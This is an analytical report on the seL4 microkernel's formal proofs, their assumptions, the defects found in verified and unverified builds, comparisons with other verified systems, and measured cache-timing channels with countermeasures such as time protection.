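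*The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) dates a corresponding proof for 64-bit RISC-V to May 2021. The Foundation also claims this proof on its introductory pages but does not mention it in its list of verified configurations. The list includes no such proof for 64-bit Arm or Intel-compatible processors either, so their users still have to trust GCC. Heiser's statement in March 2026 that the seL4 proofs remove the compiler from the trusted code is therefore too broad. With funding from the Foundation, Nick Spinale of the Colias Group has resumed work to strengthen and extend the tools.

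The check replaces trust in the compiler with trust in several smaller things: the model of the instruction set, the step that reads the kernel file, the translation into graphs, and the two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR. The Foundation acknowledges that the solvers do not offer the same assurance as Isabelle. But a solver error does harm only if it hides a real mismatch between this kernel's C code and its machine code. Both faults would have to occur together, which is much less likely than a single compiler bug.

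### The logic and the proof checker

The proof also assumes that the axioms of higher-order logic, the logic of Isabelle/HOL, do not contradict each other, and that Isabelle has checked this particular proof correctly. The Foundation leaves these two assumptions off its main list because they are so general.

If axioms contradict each other, one can use them to prove any statement, including that a broken kernel is correct. No proof within the logic could rule this out, because a contradictory logic would also let one prove that it is consistent. The Foundation answers that mathematics in general would then have a much bigger problem than one kernel. This shows that seL4 runs no special risk of resting on contradictory axioms, though not that its axioms are consistent.

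The second assumption concerns the proof software, Isabelle, which follows the design of an earlier system called LCF. Only a small core of Isabelle can create theorems, so a bug in one of its automatic methods normally makes a proof fail rather than producing a false theorem. A separate, smaller program can also recheck the finished proof.

Isabelle lets users write "sorry" in place of a proof, which makes it accept the statement provisionally. While such gaps remain, the final theorem depends on unproved claims. The seL4 team removed its last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, and the developers count the proof as complete from that day.

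The Foundation ranks both risks below the others and advises anyone concerned about the proof to worry instead about the assembly code, the hardware and the rest of the main list. Checking a proof is a simple, mechanical task, even though finding one is hard. A bug in the core would matter only if it affected a step the seL4 proof uses, at a point where the claim is false.

Experience supports this ranking. The Foundation reports small defects over the years in every class of unverified code, and no functional correctness defects in verified code. If Isabelle had accepted a seriously flawed proof, some of the resulting errors would probably have surfaced by now, although an error in a rarely used path could remain undiscovered. The developers' priorities follow the same order. For seL4 17.0.0, released after July 2026, they audited unverified code in verified configurations, and thanked the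 AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

### Which kernels have which proofs

The assumptions apply only where something has been proved, and what has been proved differs between builds. The table combines the Foundation's list of configurations with two later results. On 29 June, Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof of functional correctness for the mixed-criticality version (MCS) on RISC-V, which the July release notes confirm. On 21 August, it announced a proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm. A dash means that the Foundation lists no such proof.

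| Build | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code | System initialiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with floating point | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| 32-bit Arm, MCS | Down to the detailed design | – | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Started |
| 64-bit Arm, MCS | In progress | – | – | – | – |
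| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes; fastpath in progress | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021, absent from the list | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V, MCS | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Intel-compatible | Yes, without the fastpath | – | – | – | – |

Only the plain 32-bit Arm build has every proof, and it supports neither floating-point arithmetic nor virtual machines. A carmaker that wants the MCS version's processor-time budgets can now get a proof that the C code is correct, but not yet one that the build keeps components apart. On 64-bit Arm, it can get the security proofs but not the budgets, and it has to trust the compiler.

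Small changes to the build options can produce a kernel that is no longer in a verified configuration. Until July 2026, one setting for 32-bit Arm with virtualisation had different defaults in release and verification builds, so a developer who left it unchanged got a kernel that differed from the one in the proof. The 16.0.0 release gave both builds the same default.

Whether the proof applies also depends on the board. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists a proof configuration for only one physical RISC-V board, the HiFive Unleashed. It lists none for Ariane, which uses CVA6, the processor design from which Sillitoe and colleagues are deriving instruction times. The Foundation's *Development Roadmap* reports that tools now support verification on every Arm platform, as part of an effort to let developers move the proofs to new boards without an expert.

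All these proofs are for a kernel running on one processor core. In *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, Lewis (2024) explains in a footnote to seL4's usual slogan that the assurance holds "when running sequentially, without interference". The theorem treats each kernel call as one uninterrupted run from a starting state to a final one. With two cores, a second call could change the kernel's records while the first was still reading them.

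seL4 has an unverified version for several cores in which a lock lets only one core work in the kernel at a time. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW found that this can add around 50% to the cost of critical operations. The alternative is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core and needs no such lock. If no copy touches another's data, each one runs much as the existing proof describes, though somebody has to prove that they stay apart. The Foundation expects to finish that project in the third quarter of 2028.

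## Defects found in seL4 during and after the proof

People were finding faults in seL4 before the proof existed, and the developers have published counts of the early faults and descriptions of many later ones. This record covers compiled kernels running on real processors, so it can show that one of the proof's assumptions is false, which the theorem cannot do. However, it includes only faults that someone noticed and reported.

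### Bugs in the original C code

According to Klein's account for practitioners, after some initial debugging the team used the kernel for student projects for more than six months, moved it to a second processor architecture and ran a static analysis tool over the code. These activities turned up 16 bugs. The static analysis tool found two of them and also produced hundreds of false alarms. After that, the kernel did everything the students wanted.

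The team then verified the C code and found 144 more bugs. Use, porting and static analysis had found only 16 of the 160 bugs. The 144 come to about 19 per thousand lines of verified code. Heiser quotes a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines for mainstream operating systems. The comparison is unfair to seL4's programmers, because their kernel was an internal alpha release that nobody had tested extensively.

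Most of the 144 bugs had simple causes. Programmers had made typos, misread the specification, or forgotten to update part of the code when the specification changed. Some functions lacked a check on arguments from user programs. Others had a side effect in the middle of an operation that broke an invariant elsewhere in the kernel.

One bug was in how the kernel checked for interrupts on ARM processors. The interrupt controller returns 0xFF (255) when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the kernel tested for this value, but in one place it tested for zero instead and would have treated 255 as the number of a real interrupt.

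Klein reports that almost all of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole, however trivial their cause. None was a flaw in an algorithm, since the team had already found those while proving properties of the specification and the detailed design. That work was 95% complete before anyone wrote the C code. The team fixed about 150 issues in the specification and about 150 in the design, bringing the total to roughly 460.

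All of these numbers come from the team itself. They are good evidence that a proof finds bugs that months of ordinary use do not, but they don't show how many errors remained where the code and the specification agreed.

### Zero defects in verified code

In its overview of the proofs, the seL4 Foundation states that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect in verified code since the integrity proofs. By contrast, it reports defects in the multicore and Intel virtualisation code, which have no proofs, and small defects in every kind of unverified code inside verified configurations.

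A functional correctness defect could exist despite the proof only if Isabelle had a fault or the formal model of C differed from what the compiler does. Nobody has found such a defect in more than 15 years, which is mainly evidence that Isabelle and the C model are reliable. The Foundation calls this unsurprising, since "we have a proof for that after all".

The seL4 Foundation's release notes help people who run a verified build work out how often it has misbehaved for any reason.

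### Security-relevant defects since 2024

The table lists every defect that the Foundation filed under security-relevant changes in versions 13.0.0, 14.0.0 and 16.0.0. The descriptions and severity ratings come from its July 2024 notes, *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and its July 2026 notes. "Assumption" in the last column means that the fault involves hardware or low-level code that the proof assumes to be correct.

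| Version | Defect | Effect | Severity | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | Null pointer when sending an interrupt to an unattached virtual processor; multicore Arm with virtualisation | Crash | Critical | Unverified configuration |
| 13.0.0 | Cache operation on a page without a writable mapping; 64-bit Arm without virtualisation | Crash | Critical | Unverified configuration |
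| 13.0.0 | Flush of cleared memory stops before main memory; Arm | Old contents remain readable | Medium | Assumption |
| 14.0.0 | Wrong records for virtual processors; Intel-compatible with virtualisation | Crash | Critical | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0 | Cache operation through a stale capability; 32-bit Arm without virtualisation | Crash | Critical | Assumption, including in verified builds |
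| 16.0.0 | Jump to an address of the attacker's choice; 64-bit Intel-compatible with 64-bit virtual machines | Attacker's code runs in kernel mode | Critical | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0 | Register `PAR_EL1` not kept separate between threads; Arm with virtualisation | One thread overwrites another's value | Medium | Assumption, including in verified builds |

Four of the seven defects were in unverified configurations and three involved assumptions. None involved verified C code departing from its specification, so the notes support the Foundation's claim. *seL4 15.0.0* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2026), the notes for the March 2026 release, lists no security-relevant changes.

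A later release, 17.0.0, contained security-relevant changes. The seL4 Foundation said in its announcement that the issues were in unverified configurations and in code outside the scope of the proofs.

The four defects in unverified configurations include kinds of error that the theorem excludes in verified ones. One is a null pointer dereference. Another, in `restore_vmx()`, let an attacker run their own code in the kernel. To exploit it, a malicious virtual machine and its monitor, the user-level program that manages it, had to work together to make the processor fail to enter the virtual machine. The kernel then jumped to an address that they had prepared.

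That defect affected versions 13.0.0 to 15.0.0. The developers had added support for 64-bit virtual machines on Intel-compatible processors in 13.0.0, which also fixed the first three defects in the table. In March 2026, while the defect was still present, Heiser wrote that a virtual machine's monitor "cannot break isolation". But on 64-bit Intel-compatible builds with 64-bit virtual machine support, a monitor with a cooperating guest could take over the kernel.

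The defect fixed in 14.0.0 was much older, affecting every version since 4.0.0. A program could trigger it by creating several virtual processors from one region of free memory, or by deleting and creating them in the right order. Components in systems built with Microkit or CAmkES, another framework for systems whose components are fixed in advance, do not normally have the necessary capabilities. In systems that allocate memory while running, a program that manages memory for other programs would commonly hold them.

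### Memory that the kernel had cleared

Before the kernel lets a program reuse a page, it overwrites the page with zeros. These zeros may exist only in the cache, so the kernel has to flush them to main memory. On some Arm processors, the kernel's flush stopped at an intermediate cache level. A program that had mapped the page in a way that bypasses the cache could still read the old contents.

The Foundation considers the defect hard to exploit because secure systems already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries, so any leak stays within one domain. But it also writes that the defect "breaks functional correctness" in the sense that a cleared page may not look cleared. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of zero functional correctness defects unless one counts the defect as a false assumption about caches.

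That is a reasonable way to count it. The formal model has no cache, so the proof could not have distinguished a flush that stops too early from one that reaches main memory. But a user who reads the specification would expect zeros and could get something else.

### The crash on 32-bit Arm

The most instructive defect could let a user program crash a verified build. It affected every version before 16.0.0 on 32-bit Arm without virtualisation. The developers published seL4's source code in July 2014, so the defect was open to public inspection for almost twelve years. The affected builds include the plain 32-bit Arm configuration, the only one with every proof.

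The crash involves a capability to a page of memory. Such a capability also records the address at which the page appears in a program's address space. A program could crash the machine as follows:

1. It adds a page table to an address space and maps a page through it. The page's capability now records the page's address.
2. It removes the page table. The page no longer appears at that address, but its capability still records the address. The developers call such a capability stale.
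3. It asks the kernel to perform a cache operation on the page, using the stale capability.
4. The kernel does not check whether the page still has a mapping, and it runs the cache instruction on the old address. The processor cannot find the address and raises an exception inside the kernel, which crashes the whole system.

To trigger the defect, a program needs the authority to map pages and to map and remove page tables. Microkit and CAmkES do not give their components these capabilities, so in most products built with these frameworks, components could not trigger it. But a component with a capability to unallocated memory, which seL4 calls Untyped, could create everything it needed. Untyped capabilities let a subsystem manage its own memory, which Heiser presents as one of seL4's strengths. In a system that used this feature, an untrusted subsystem could have stopped the whole machine,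 including subsystems it had no authority over.

The Foundation had fixed a related defect two years earlier. On 64-bit Arm without virtualisation, a cache operation could crash the kernel if the page had no writable mapping. According to the notes for that fix, 32-bit Arm did not have that problem, and no one has shown otherwise. The stale-capability defect on 32-bit Arm was not fixed until July 2026.

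### What remains of "no crashes"

Shortly after the team finished the proof, Klein wrote that seL4 "will never allow anything to crash the kernel". In the same article, he made every such claim conditional on the proof's assumptions, which included low-level cache management. In a March 2026 article, Heiser wrote that the verification rules out kernel exceptions and crashes. He mentioned the assumptions earlier in the article, giving assembly code, boot code and hardware as examples.

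Read without the condition, both claims were false for the affected builds. With the condition, they were true but did not protect the user, because the condition did not hold. The difference lies in one premise about cache operations. In simplified form, the proof assumed:

*For every address v, the cache operation on v returns and leaves the memory that the C code uses unchanged.*

On a real processor, a weaker statement is true:

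*If v has a mapping, the cache operation on v returns and leaves that memory unchanged.*

If the team had assumed only the weaker statement, it would have had to prove at every cache operation that the address is mapped. This is false for a stale capability, so the proof would have failed and exposed the missing check. The team already treated null pointers this way, with a guard on every access.

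Strictly, a false premise removes the guarantee for the whole kernel. In practice, the kernel relies on the false part of this premise only if a program requests a cache operation on a stale capability. If none does, the rest of the argument still applies.

The case also shows that it can be hard to say whether a defect lies in verified code or in an assumption. The fix is a check that the kernel should have made before using the cache instruction, and most such checks are in verified C code, so one could reasonably call the missing check a bug in that code. The Foundation instead attributes the crash to the assumption, because without it the proof would have required the check. This position is consistent, since the developers had published the assumption long before anyone found the crash. But the defect count of zero then covers only mismatches between code and specification, and it would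 stay at zero however often the kernel crashed because of a false assumption.

### Registers that one thread can change for another

Until July 2026, Arm builds with virtualisation did not properly save and restore the `PAR_EL1` register when the kernel switched threads. The processor stores the result in this register when privileged software, such as a guest operating system in a virtual machine, runs an address-translation instruction.

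Suppose guest A requests an address translation, but the kernel switches to guest B before A reads the result from `PAR_EL1`. If B writes to that register, A will read B's value when it runs again. The attacker has to time the write precisely, and programs outside the guests' privileged mode are not at risk. The Foundation rates the severity as medium and calls the effect a limited compromise of the register's integrity.

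The affected builds include the verified one for 64-bit Arm, for which Proofcraft announced an integrity proof in April 2025. For more than a year, this build had an integrity proof but still let one guest alter a value that belonged to another. The theorem was still correct because it assumes that the kernel switches between threads correctly.

The Foundation's notes for November 2025 describe a similar omission. On 32-bit Arm with virtualisation, the kernel did not save and restore `CNTKCTL`, a register that belongs with the virtual timer. The Foundation listed this fix under general changes and the `PAR_EL1` fix under security-relevant ones. The difference may be justified, for example by what an attacker could do with each register, but it means the table's seven entries depend on the developers' judgement about what is relevant to security.

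### Faults that later proofs uncovered

Another entry from November 2025 concerns a virtual machine's timer registers. Another thread with the right capability could change them while the virtual machine was not running, but the kernel sometimes restored the old values later and lost the change. Alison Felizzi found this fault, and Ryan Barry found it independently during the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm.

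Proofcraft dates the functional correctness proof for that build to April 2024, so it was already complete and had not exposed the fault. Either the specification allowed the kernel to restore the old values, or the fault lay in register-handling code that the proof assumes is correct. The Foundation does not say which. If the specification allowed it, the case resembles the GetAddress error, where the specification included the same unwanted behaviour as the code.

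Like the original proof, the proof for the mixed-criticality version, MCS, has exposed bugs. The Foundation credits it with finding several of the issues fixed in version 16.0.0. The MCS bugs fixed in that release include two places where the kernel left information out of a fault report, and a missing check on a queue in the code for Arm virtual processors. The Foundation does not say which of these the proof found.

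Version 14.0.0 had already corrected the MCS reply to the yieldTo call. The kernel had reported a length of zero for non-empty replies, the same mistake as in GetAddress, and had replied to callers that wanted no reply. The Foundation thought few users would notice this in normal use.

### Who has looked for defects

The Foundation publishes the record, and most of the entries come from the people who write seL4, verify it and sell services for it. They benefit from the claim of zero defects, but they have also published embarrassing defects, with affected versions and instructions for triggering them, which makes it less likely that they are hiding others.

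Outsiders have also examined the kernel. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality reported and fixed the Intel virtualisation defect in version 14.0.0. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which also funds part of the verification work, reported two potential issues in the code that controls the address-translation cache (TLB) on 32-bit Arm. In one, the kernel sent Cortex-A9 processors instructions that Arm documents only for the Cortex-A8. The developers removed the instructions after concluding that the processors had ignored them.

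The other report concerned a counter that a function used without checking its range. The developers found that the kernel calls the function at most twice per core, so the counter could not go out of range. They added a check anyway, because a reader would have to trace every path to the call to see this. Neither report revealed a working exploit, but they show that outside experts have read at least some of the low-level code line by line.

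The issues Anthropic reported before version 17.0.0 are further evidence of outside scrutiny, but the Foundation does not say how much effort went into examining the verified code. An audit that concentrated on unverified code would find its defects there whether or not the verified code had any.

How much does a record of zero say if nobody was looking especially hard? A rough calculation gives some idea. By Heiser's rule of thumb, 10,000 lines of code would contain 10 to 30 bugs. In the original kernel, ordinary use, porting and static analysis found about one bug in ten. If each remaining bug had the same 10% chance of coming to light, the probability that none would is

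0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% for ten bugs, and 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% for thirty.

The real probabilities are probably much lower, since seL4 has been tested and used for more than 15 years, not just a few months. Even so, a small program can contain bugs after a long time with none reported. The record of zero reported bugs is persuasive mainly because it agrees with a machine-checked proof.

Comparing verified with unverified parts of the kernel gives somewhat better evidence. The same developers maintain both, and people report defects in both through the same channels. People keep reporting defects in the unverified parts, some of which are very short. But the proof does not account for the entire difference, because code for several cores, caches and virtual machines is harder to write and test than most of the rest, and some of it is newer.

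### Csmith and the CompCert compiler

Researchers have tested another verified program, the C compiler CompCert, much more systematically. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested it alongside ordinary compilers such as GCC.

The Csmith tool generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so each has only one correct result. The researchers compiled every program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed, that compiler probably had a bug. This method needs no specification, so it does not repeat a specification's errors. Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

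The seL4 Foundation quotes researchers who searched for bugs in CompCert for "about six CPU-years" of computing time. They found none in its middle stages, which transform and optimise the program and are covered by CompCert's proof. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages.

CompCert did have errors outside its proof. One was in the front end, which reads the C program and had no proof at that time, and it made the compiler produce wrong code. In another case, CompCert produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for the space reserved for it. The formal model of the processor had no such limit. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into machine code, rejected these instructions, so the error did not go unnoticed. In both this case and the seL4 crash, a model allowed an instruction in circumstances where the real machine does not.

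The CompCert result is stronger evidence than seL4's record in one respect, because it came from independent researchers who described how they searched and found bugs in every other compiler they tested. No published search has compared seL4 with similar unverified kernels in this way. Such a search would be harder because few kernels share seL4's interface. Testers can check compilers by comparing their output for the same program, but for seL4 they would need another source of correct answers.

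### Bugs in verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, and reported less favorable results. Distributed systems run on several computers that exchange messages, and they have to stay consistent even when some messages arrive late or not at all.

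The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing the running systems. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. They traced the bugs to false assumptions, mostly where verified code meets unverified code, such as the code that sends messages over the network. They also found errors in specifications and in the tools that check the proofs. They found no bugs in the verified protocols. They then built testing tools for these boundary areas that automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

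The pattern is the same as in seL4 and CompCert. The study's 16 bugs show that a system with a proof can still fail in ordinary ways, and that it makes sense to search for those failures at the edges of the proof. They do not show that the proofs had little value, because the study did not measure how many bugs comparable systems without proofs have. The seL4 developers already direct many of their tests at the low-level functions that the proof assumes are correct, but the stale-capability crash still remained for years. A test would have exposed it only if the tester had thought of removing the page table first.

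### The drone challenge of 2021

In 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited participants at the DEF CON hacker conference to take over a drone running seL4. According to Heiser, nobody compromised the system. He cites the event as evidence that seL4 is ready to use.

A failed attack is weak evidence of security unless one knows how hard the attackers tried. If n independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n. If 30 skilled teams failed, the next team could still have up to a 10% chance of success. Heiser does not say how many people took part, how long they had, or what access they had to the drone. Participants at the same event are also unlikely to be fully independent, since many would try the same well-known techniques first.

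A contestant who knew how to break into a kernel used in national security systems might also have preferred to keep the method secret. The result depends on the whole drone, too. An attack can fail because the kernel keeps components apart, because the components facing the attacker have few bugs, or because nobody had time to understand the system.

Every version of seL4 available in 2021 had the stale-capability crash bug on 32-bit Arm without virtualisation. Heiser does not name the drone's processor, so the drone may not have been vulnerable. Even if it was, a participant would have needed control of a program with the right capabilities to trigger the crash.

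## Timing channels measured on seL4

A program can learn another program's secrets from how long operations take, even if the kernel meets its specification and the designer has configured the system well. seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover these leaks. Most of what is known about them comes from experiments in which researchers ran attack programs on seL4 and calculated how much information leaked.

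### Why the theorem leaves out time

The confidentiality theorem compares what an observer can read in two runs, as defined by a formal model of the machine that contains registers, memory and the kernel's own records. Trustworthy Systems calls a leak through one of these a storage channel. A timing channel carries information in how long an operation takes.

The formal model includes neither a processor cycle counter nor cache contents. If a read takes 4 cycles in one run and 200 in another but returns the same value, the two runs are identical in the model. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) claims confidentiality for storage channels and "logical time", roughly the order of events, but excludes fine-grained hardware timing.

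The instruction set, which defines what each instruction does, also leaves out how long each one takes. Heiser notes that this omission is intentional, and it lets manufacturers sell faster chips that run the same programs. A proof based on the instruction set therefore has no information about timing.

This gap affects only the confidentiality proof, because a slow call with the right outcome satisfies both functional correctness and integrity. An attacker who learns a signing key through a timing leak can still send forged commands that other components will accept.

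### How one component reads another's activity from a cache

A processor's cache holds copies of memory in blocks of 32 or 64 bytes called lines. The cache is divided into many small sets, and a block's address determines which set it can go into. When a set is full, a new block replaces an old one.

Suppose the network driver and the key store from the earlier example run in separate scheduling domains and share no memory. The key store encrypts data with code that looks up one of four table entries, and two bits of the key decide which. Each entry goes into a different cache set. The driver can then attack as follows:

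1. During its turn, it reads enough of its own memory to fill all four sets.
2. The key store takes its turn and reads one table entry, which pushes the driver's data out of one set.
3. The driver reads its own memory again and measures how long each read takes.

With made-up numbers, it might see this:

| Cache set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read the driver's data (cycles) | 4 | 4 | 200 | 4 |

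The slow read shows that the key store used entry 2, so the two key bits are 1 and 0. The driver read only its own memory, so neither page tables nor capabilities could stop it. Security researchers call this method prime and probe. A real attack has to repeat it many times, because other activity also disturbs the cache.

In this example the key store leaks by accident, so the leak is a side channel. If malicious code in the key store deliberately touched certain cache sets to send a message, the leak would be a covert channel. The seL4 experiments mostly measure covert channels, which are the worst case because the sender cooperates. Other parts of a processor can carry such signals too, including the TLB, which stores recent address translations, and the branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will go at its next decision.

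### Channel capacity

Information theory gives a measure of how bad a leak is. Treat the leak as a pipe: the sender puts in an input x, such as the number of cache lines it touches, and the receiver gets an output y, such as a measured time. The channel's capacity is the largest average amount of information, in bits, that one output can reveal about the input:

C = max Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ ( p(y|x) / p(y) )

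The sum is over all inputs and outputs, and the maximum is over every choice of how often the sender uses each input. Multiplying C by the number of observations per second gives the bandwidth in bits per second.

For a small example, let the sender either fill the cache or leave it alone, 100 times a second. The receiver decides each time which of the two happened:

| How often the receiver is wrong | Capacity per observation | Bandwidth |
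|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 100 bits per second |
| 11% of the time | 0.5 bits | 50 bits per second |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |

At 50 bits per second, leaking a 256-bit key takes about five seconds. If the sender uses two signals and the error rate is 50%, the receiver learns nothing, because its guesses are no better than chance. With more signals, each observation can carry more than one bit. If the receiver can reliably tell 128 signals apart, each observation carries 7 bits, since 2⁷ = 128.

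Measured capacities are never exactly zero, because with a limited number of samples the outputs for two inputs always differ slightly by chance, and the calculation counts this difference as a small leak. Researchers therefore simulate channels with no leak and see how large their apparent capacity gets. A measurement above that limit is evidence of a real leak, while one below it means only that no leak was detected.

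### Six processors in 2014

Cock, Ge and colleagues published the first large set of measurements on seL4 in *The Last Mile* (2014). They tested six processors released between 2005 and 2012, five with Arm cores and one from Intel, and collected about 2,000 hours of observations over a year.

The sender and the receiver took turns on one core. The sender pushed a chosen number of cache lines out of the cache. The receiver then touched as many lines of its own memory as it could before its turn ended, while a helper thread read its progress. The more lines the sender had pushed out, the fewer the receiver touched. The receiver needed no clock, because the kernel's regular timer interrupt served as one. On Samsung's Exynos4412, each observation took three one-millisecond turns and leaked 7 bits, or about 2,300 bits per second.

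One of the two countermeasures the team tried, instruction-based scheduling, ends each turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. A receiver slowed by cache misses therefore gets a longer turn and makes the same progress. On Arm this required changing only 18 lines of kernel code. The method works only if the receiver has no other clock, so the receiver cannot have a network connection, for example.

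Cache colouring instead stops the two programs from competing for the same sets. A block's physical address determines its cache set, and system software chooses which physical pages each program gets. It can therefore give the two programs pages that never fall into the same sets. Pages that share sets have the same colour, and the number of colours is

cache size / (lines per set × page size)

The Exynos4412's second-level cache is 1 MiB with 16 lines per set, so 4 KiB pages give it 16 colours. The small first-level caches cannot be split by colour, so the kernel has to clear them whenever it switches between the two programs.

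The table gives the bandwidths in bits per second:

| Processor | Year | No countermeasure | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 (Arm) | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| E6550 (Intel) | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730 (Arm) | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 (Arm) | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| iMX.6 (Arm) | 2011 | 2,100 | not tested | 12 |
| Exynos4412 (Arm) | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

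Both countermeasures removed most of the leak on the simpler chips but did worse on the more complex ones. All but one of the figures in the last two columns are above the limit for a channel with no leak. The exception is the E6550 with instruction-based scheduling, where the measured 9.5 was below the limit of 11, so that test did not show whether a leak remained.

On the Exynos4412, instruction-based scheduling failed because the processor raised the interrupt between 40 and 120 cycles late, depending on how often the running program had to wait for memory. The sender could influence this delay, so the receiver's count still varied. With colouring, the two programs still competed for space in the TLB. Clearing the TLB as well reduced the leak from 27 to 25 bits per second, and Cock and colleagues could not find the source of the remaining leak. In theory, that rate is enough to leak a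 1,024-bit key in just over 40 seconds.

The AM3358 results show why a small measured bandwidth is not a safe upper limit. With colouring, the standard attack leaked 5 bits per second on this chip, but measuring how long the helper thread waited raised that to 2,900. A difference of a few cycles determined whether that thread stopped at once or waited for an entire turn, which amplified the signal. Each figure in the table is the capacity of one attack, and a different attack may leak more.

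The tests also revealed a previously unreported leak. On Arm processors, the cycle counter misses a cycle when the branch predictor guesses wrong. The resulting channel carried 1,100 bits per second. A kernel can close it by giving each program its own virtual counter.

Cock and colleagues also experimented with Lucky Thirteen, a network attack in which a remote client sends two kinds of packet to a server that uses the encryption library OpenSSL and tells them apart by the response time. OpenSSL's developers had already released a fix, but on Arm the fixed version still leaked. Cock and colleagues used seL4's scheduling to hold back each response until a set time. This hid more of the variation than OpenSSL's fix did, and added about 10 µs of delay instead of 60 µs.

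### Time protection

The 2014 experiments dealt with one leak at a time. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) proposed a general rule that two domains must never share hardware that retains traces of what a program did. The kernel has to either divide such hardware between them or clear it before the next domain's turn.

An experimental version of seL4 uses several measures against timing channels. One is to give each domain its own copy of the kernel, in memory of its own cache colours. An attack on a system where only user memory was coloured showed why this is needed. The sender made one of three system calls or none, and the receiver checked which cache sets the kernel's code had used. This leaked 0.79 bits every 2 ms, or 395 bits per second. The kernel copies share only a little data, such as the heads of the scheduler's queues, and the kernel reads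 all of it in a fixed order at each domain switch.

At each switch between domains, the kernel also clears the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictor. Intel's processors had no instruction the team could use to clear only the first-level caches, so the kernel had to read through a buffer the size of the data cache and jump through another the size of the instruction cache.

Clearing a cache takes longer if the previous domain has changed a lot of data, because the processor must write the changes back to memory. The next domain could measure this delay. To prevent that, the kernel waits until a fixed time after the timer interrupt before starting the next domain. Ge and colleagues set this time to 58.8 µs on an Intel Core i7 and 62.5 µs on an Arm Cortex-A9. The kernel also holds back each device's interrupts until the domain they belong to is running.

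The table shows the leaks in thousandths of a bit per observation. The number in brackets is the largest value that random variation could explain, at 95% confidence:

| Where the leak occurs | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
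| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

On Arm, no value measured with protection exceeds its limit. The row for branch targets is weak evidence, though, because its limit is about ten times the leak measured without protection, so that experiment could not have detected the original leak.

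On Intel, the second-level cache still leaked clearly. The team blamed the prefetcher, a circuit that guesses which memory a program will need next and loads it in advance. Software could not reset the prefetcher's state. Switching off the data prefetcher reduced the leak to 6.4, which was still above the limit of 4.1, so a small leak remained.

On Intel, the leak through the kernel's code fell from 0.79 bits to 0.0006 bits per observation. Ge and colleagues call any leak below 0.001 bits closed or negligible, though this one was still above its limit of 0.0001 bits. At 500 observations a second, it would come to 0.3 bits per second, enough to reveal a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes if an attacker could use all of it. That is a small risk for most products, but a key that stays in use for years gives an attacker much more time.

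In a more realistic test, the team attacked the encryption program GnuPG from another core. GnuPG's decryption repeatedly squares a number, and the gaps between squarings depend on the secret key. Without protection, the spy could detect the squarings in the third-level cache, which all cores share, but it detected none with colouring.

Time protection cost little on the whole:

- Sending a message between programs took 13 to 15% longer on Arm and about the same time as before on Intel.
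- Switching domains took about 30 µs, compared with less than 1 µs in an ordinary, idle system. Clearing all the caches would have taken 271 µs on Intel and 414 µs on Arm. Turns last about 10 ms, so padding slowed programs by less than 1%.
- Restricting a program to half the cache slowed most test programs by less than 2%, and the worst case on Arm by 6.5%.

Some programs even ran faster when they shared a core with an attack program, because the attacker could no longer push the programs' data out of the cache.

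These results depend on how the system shares its cores. To prevent covert channels, only one domain may run at a time, even on a multicore processor, because programs running at the same time can signal each other through the memory bus. If a processor runs two threads at once on a single core, both must belong to the same domain. Running only one domain at a time would be very expensive for a cloud provider, which sells each core to a different customer, so Ge and colleagues aimed only to prevent side channels in that setting.

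### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that affected most of the world's computers. Both exploit the way fast processors run instructions before determining whether they should run. If the instructions should not have run, the processor discards their results, but the cache keeps traces of what they read.

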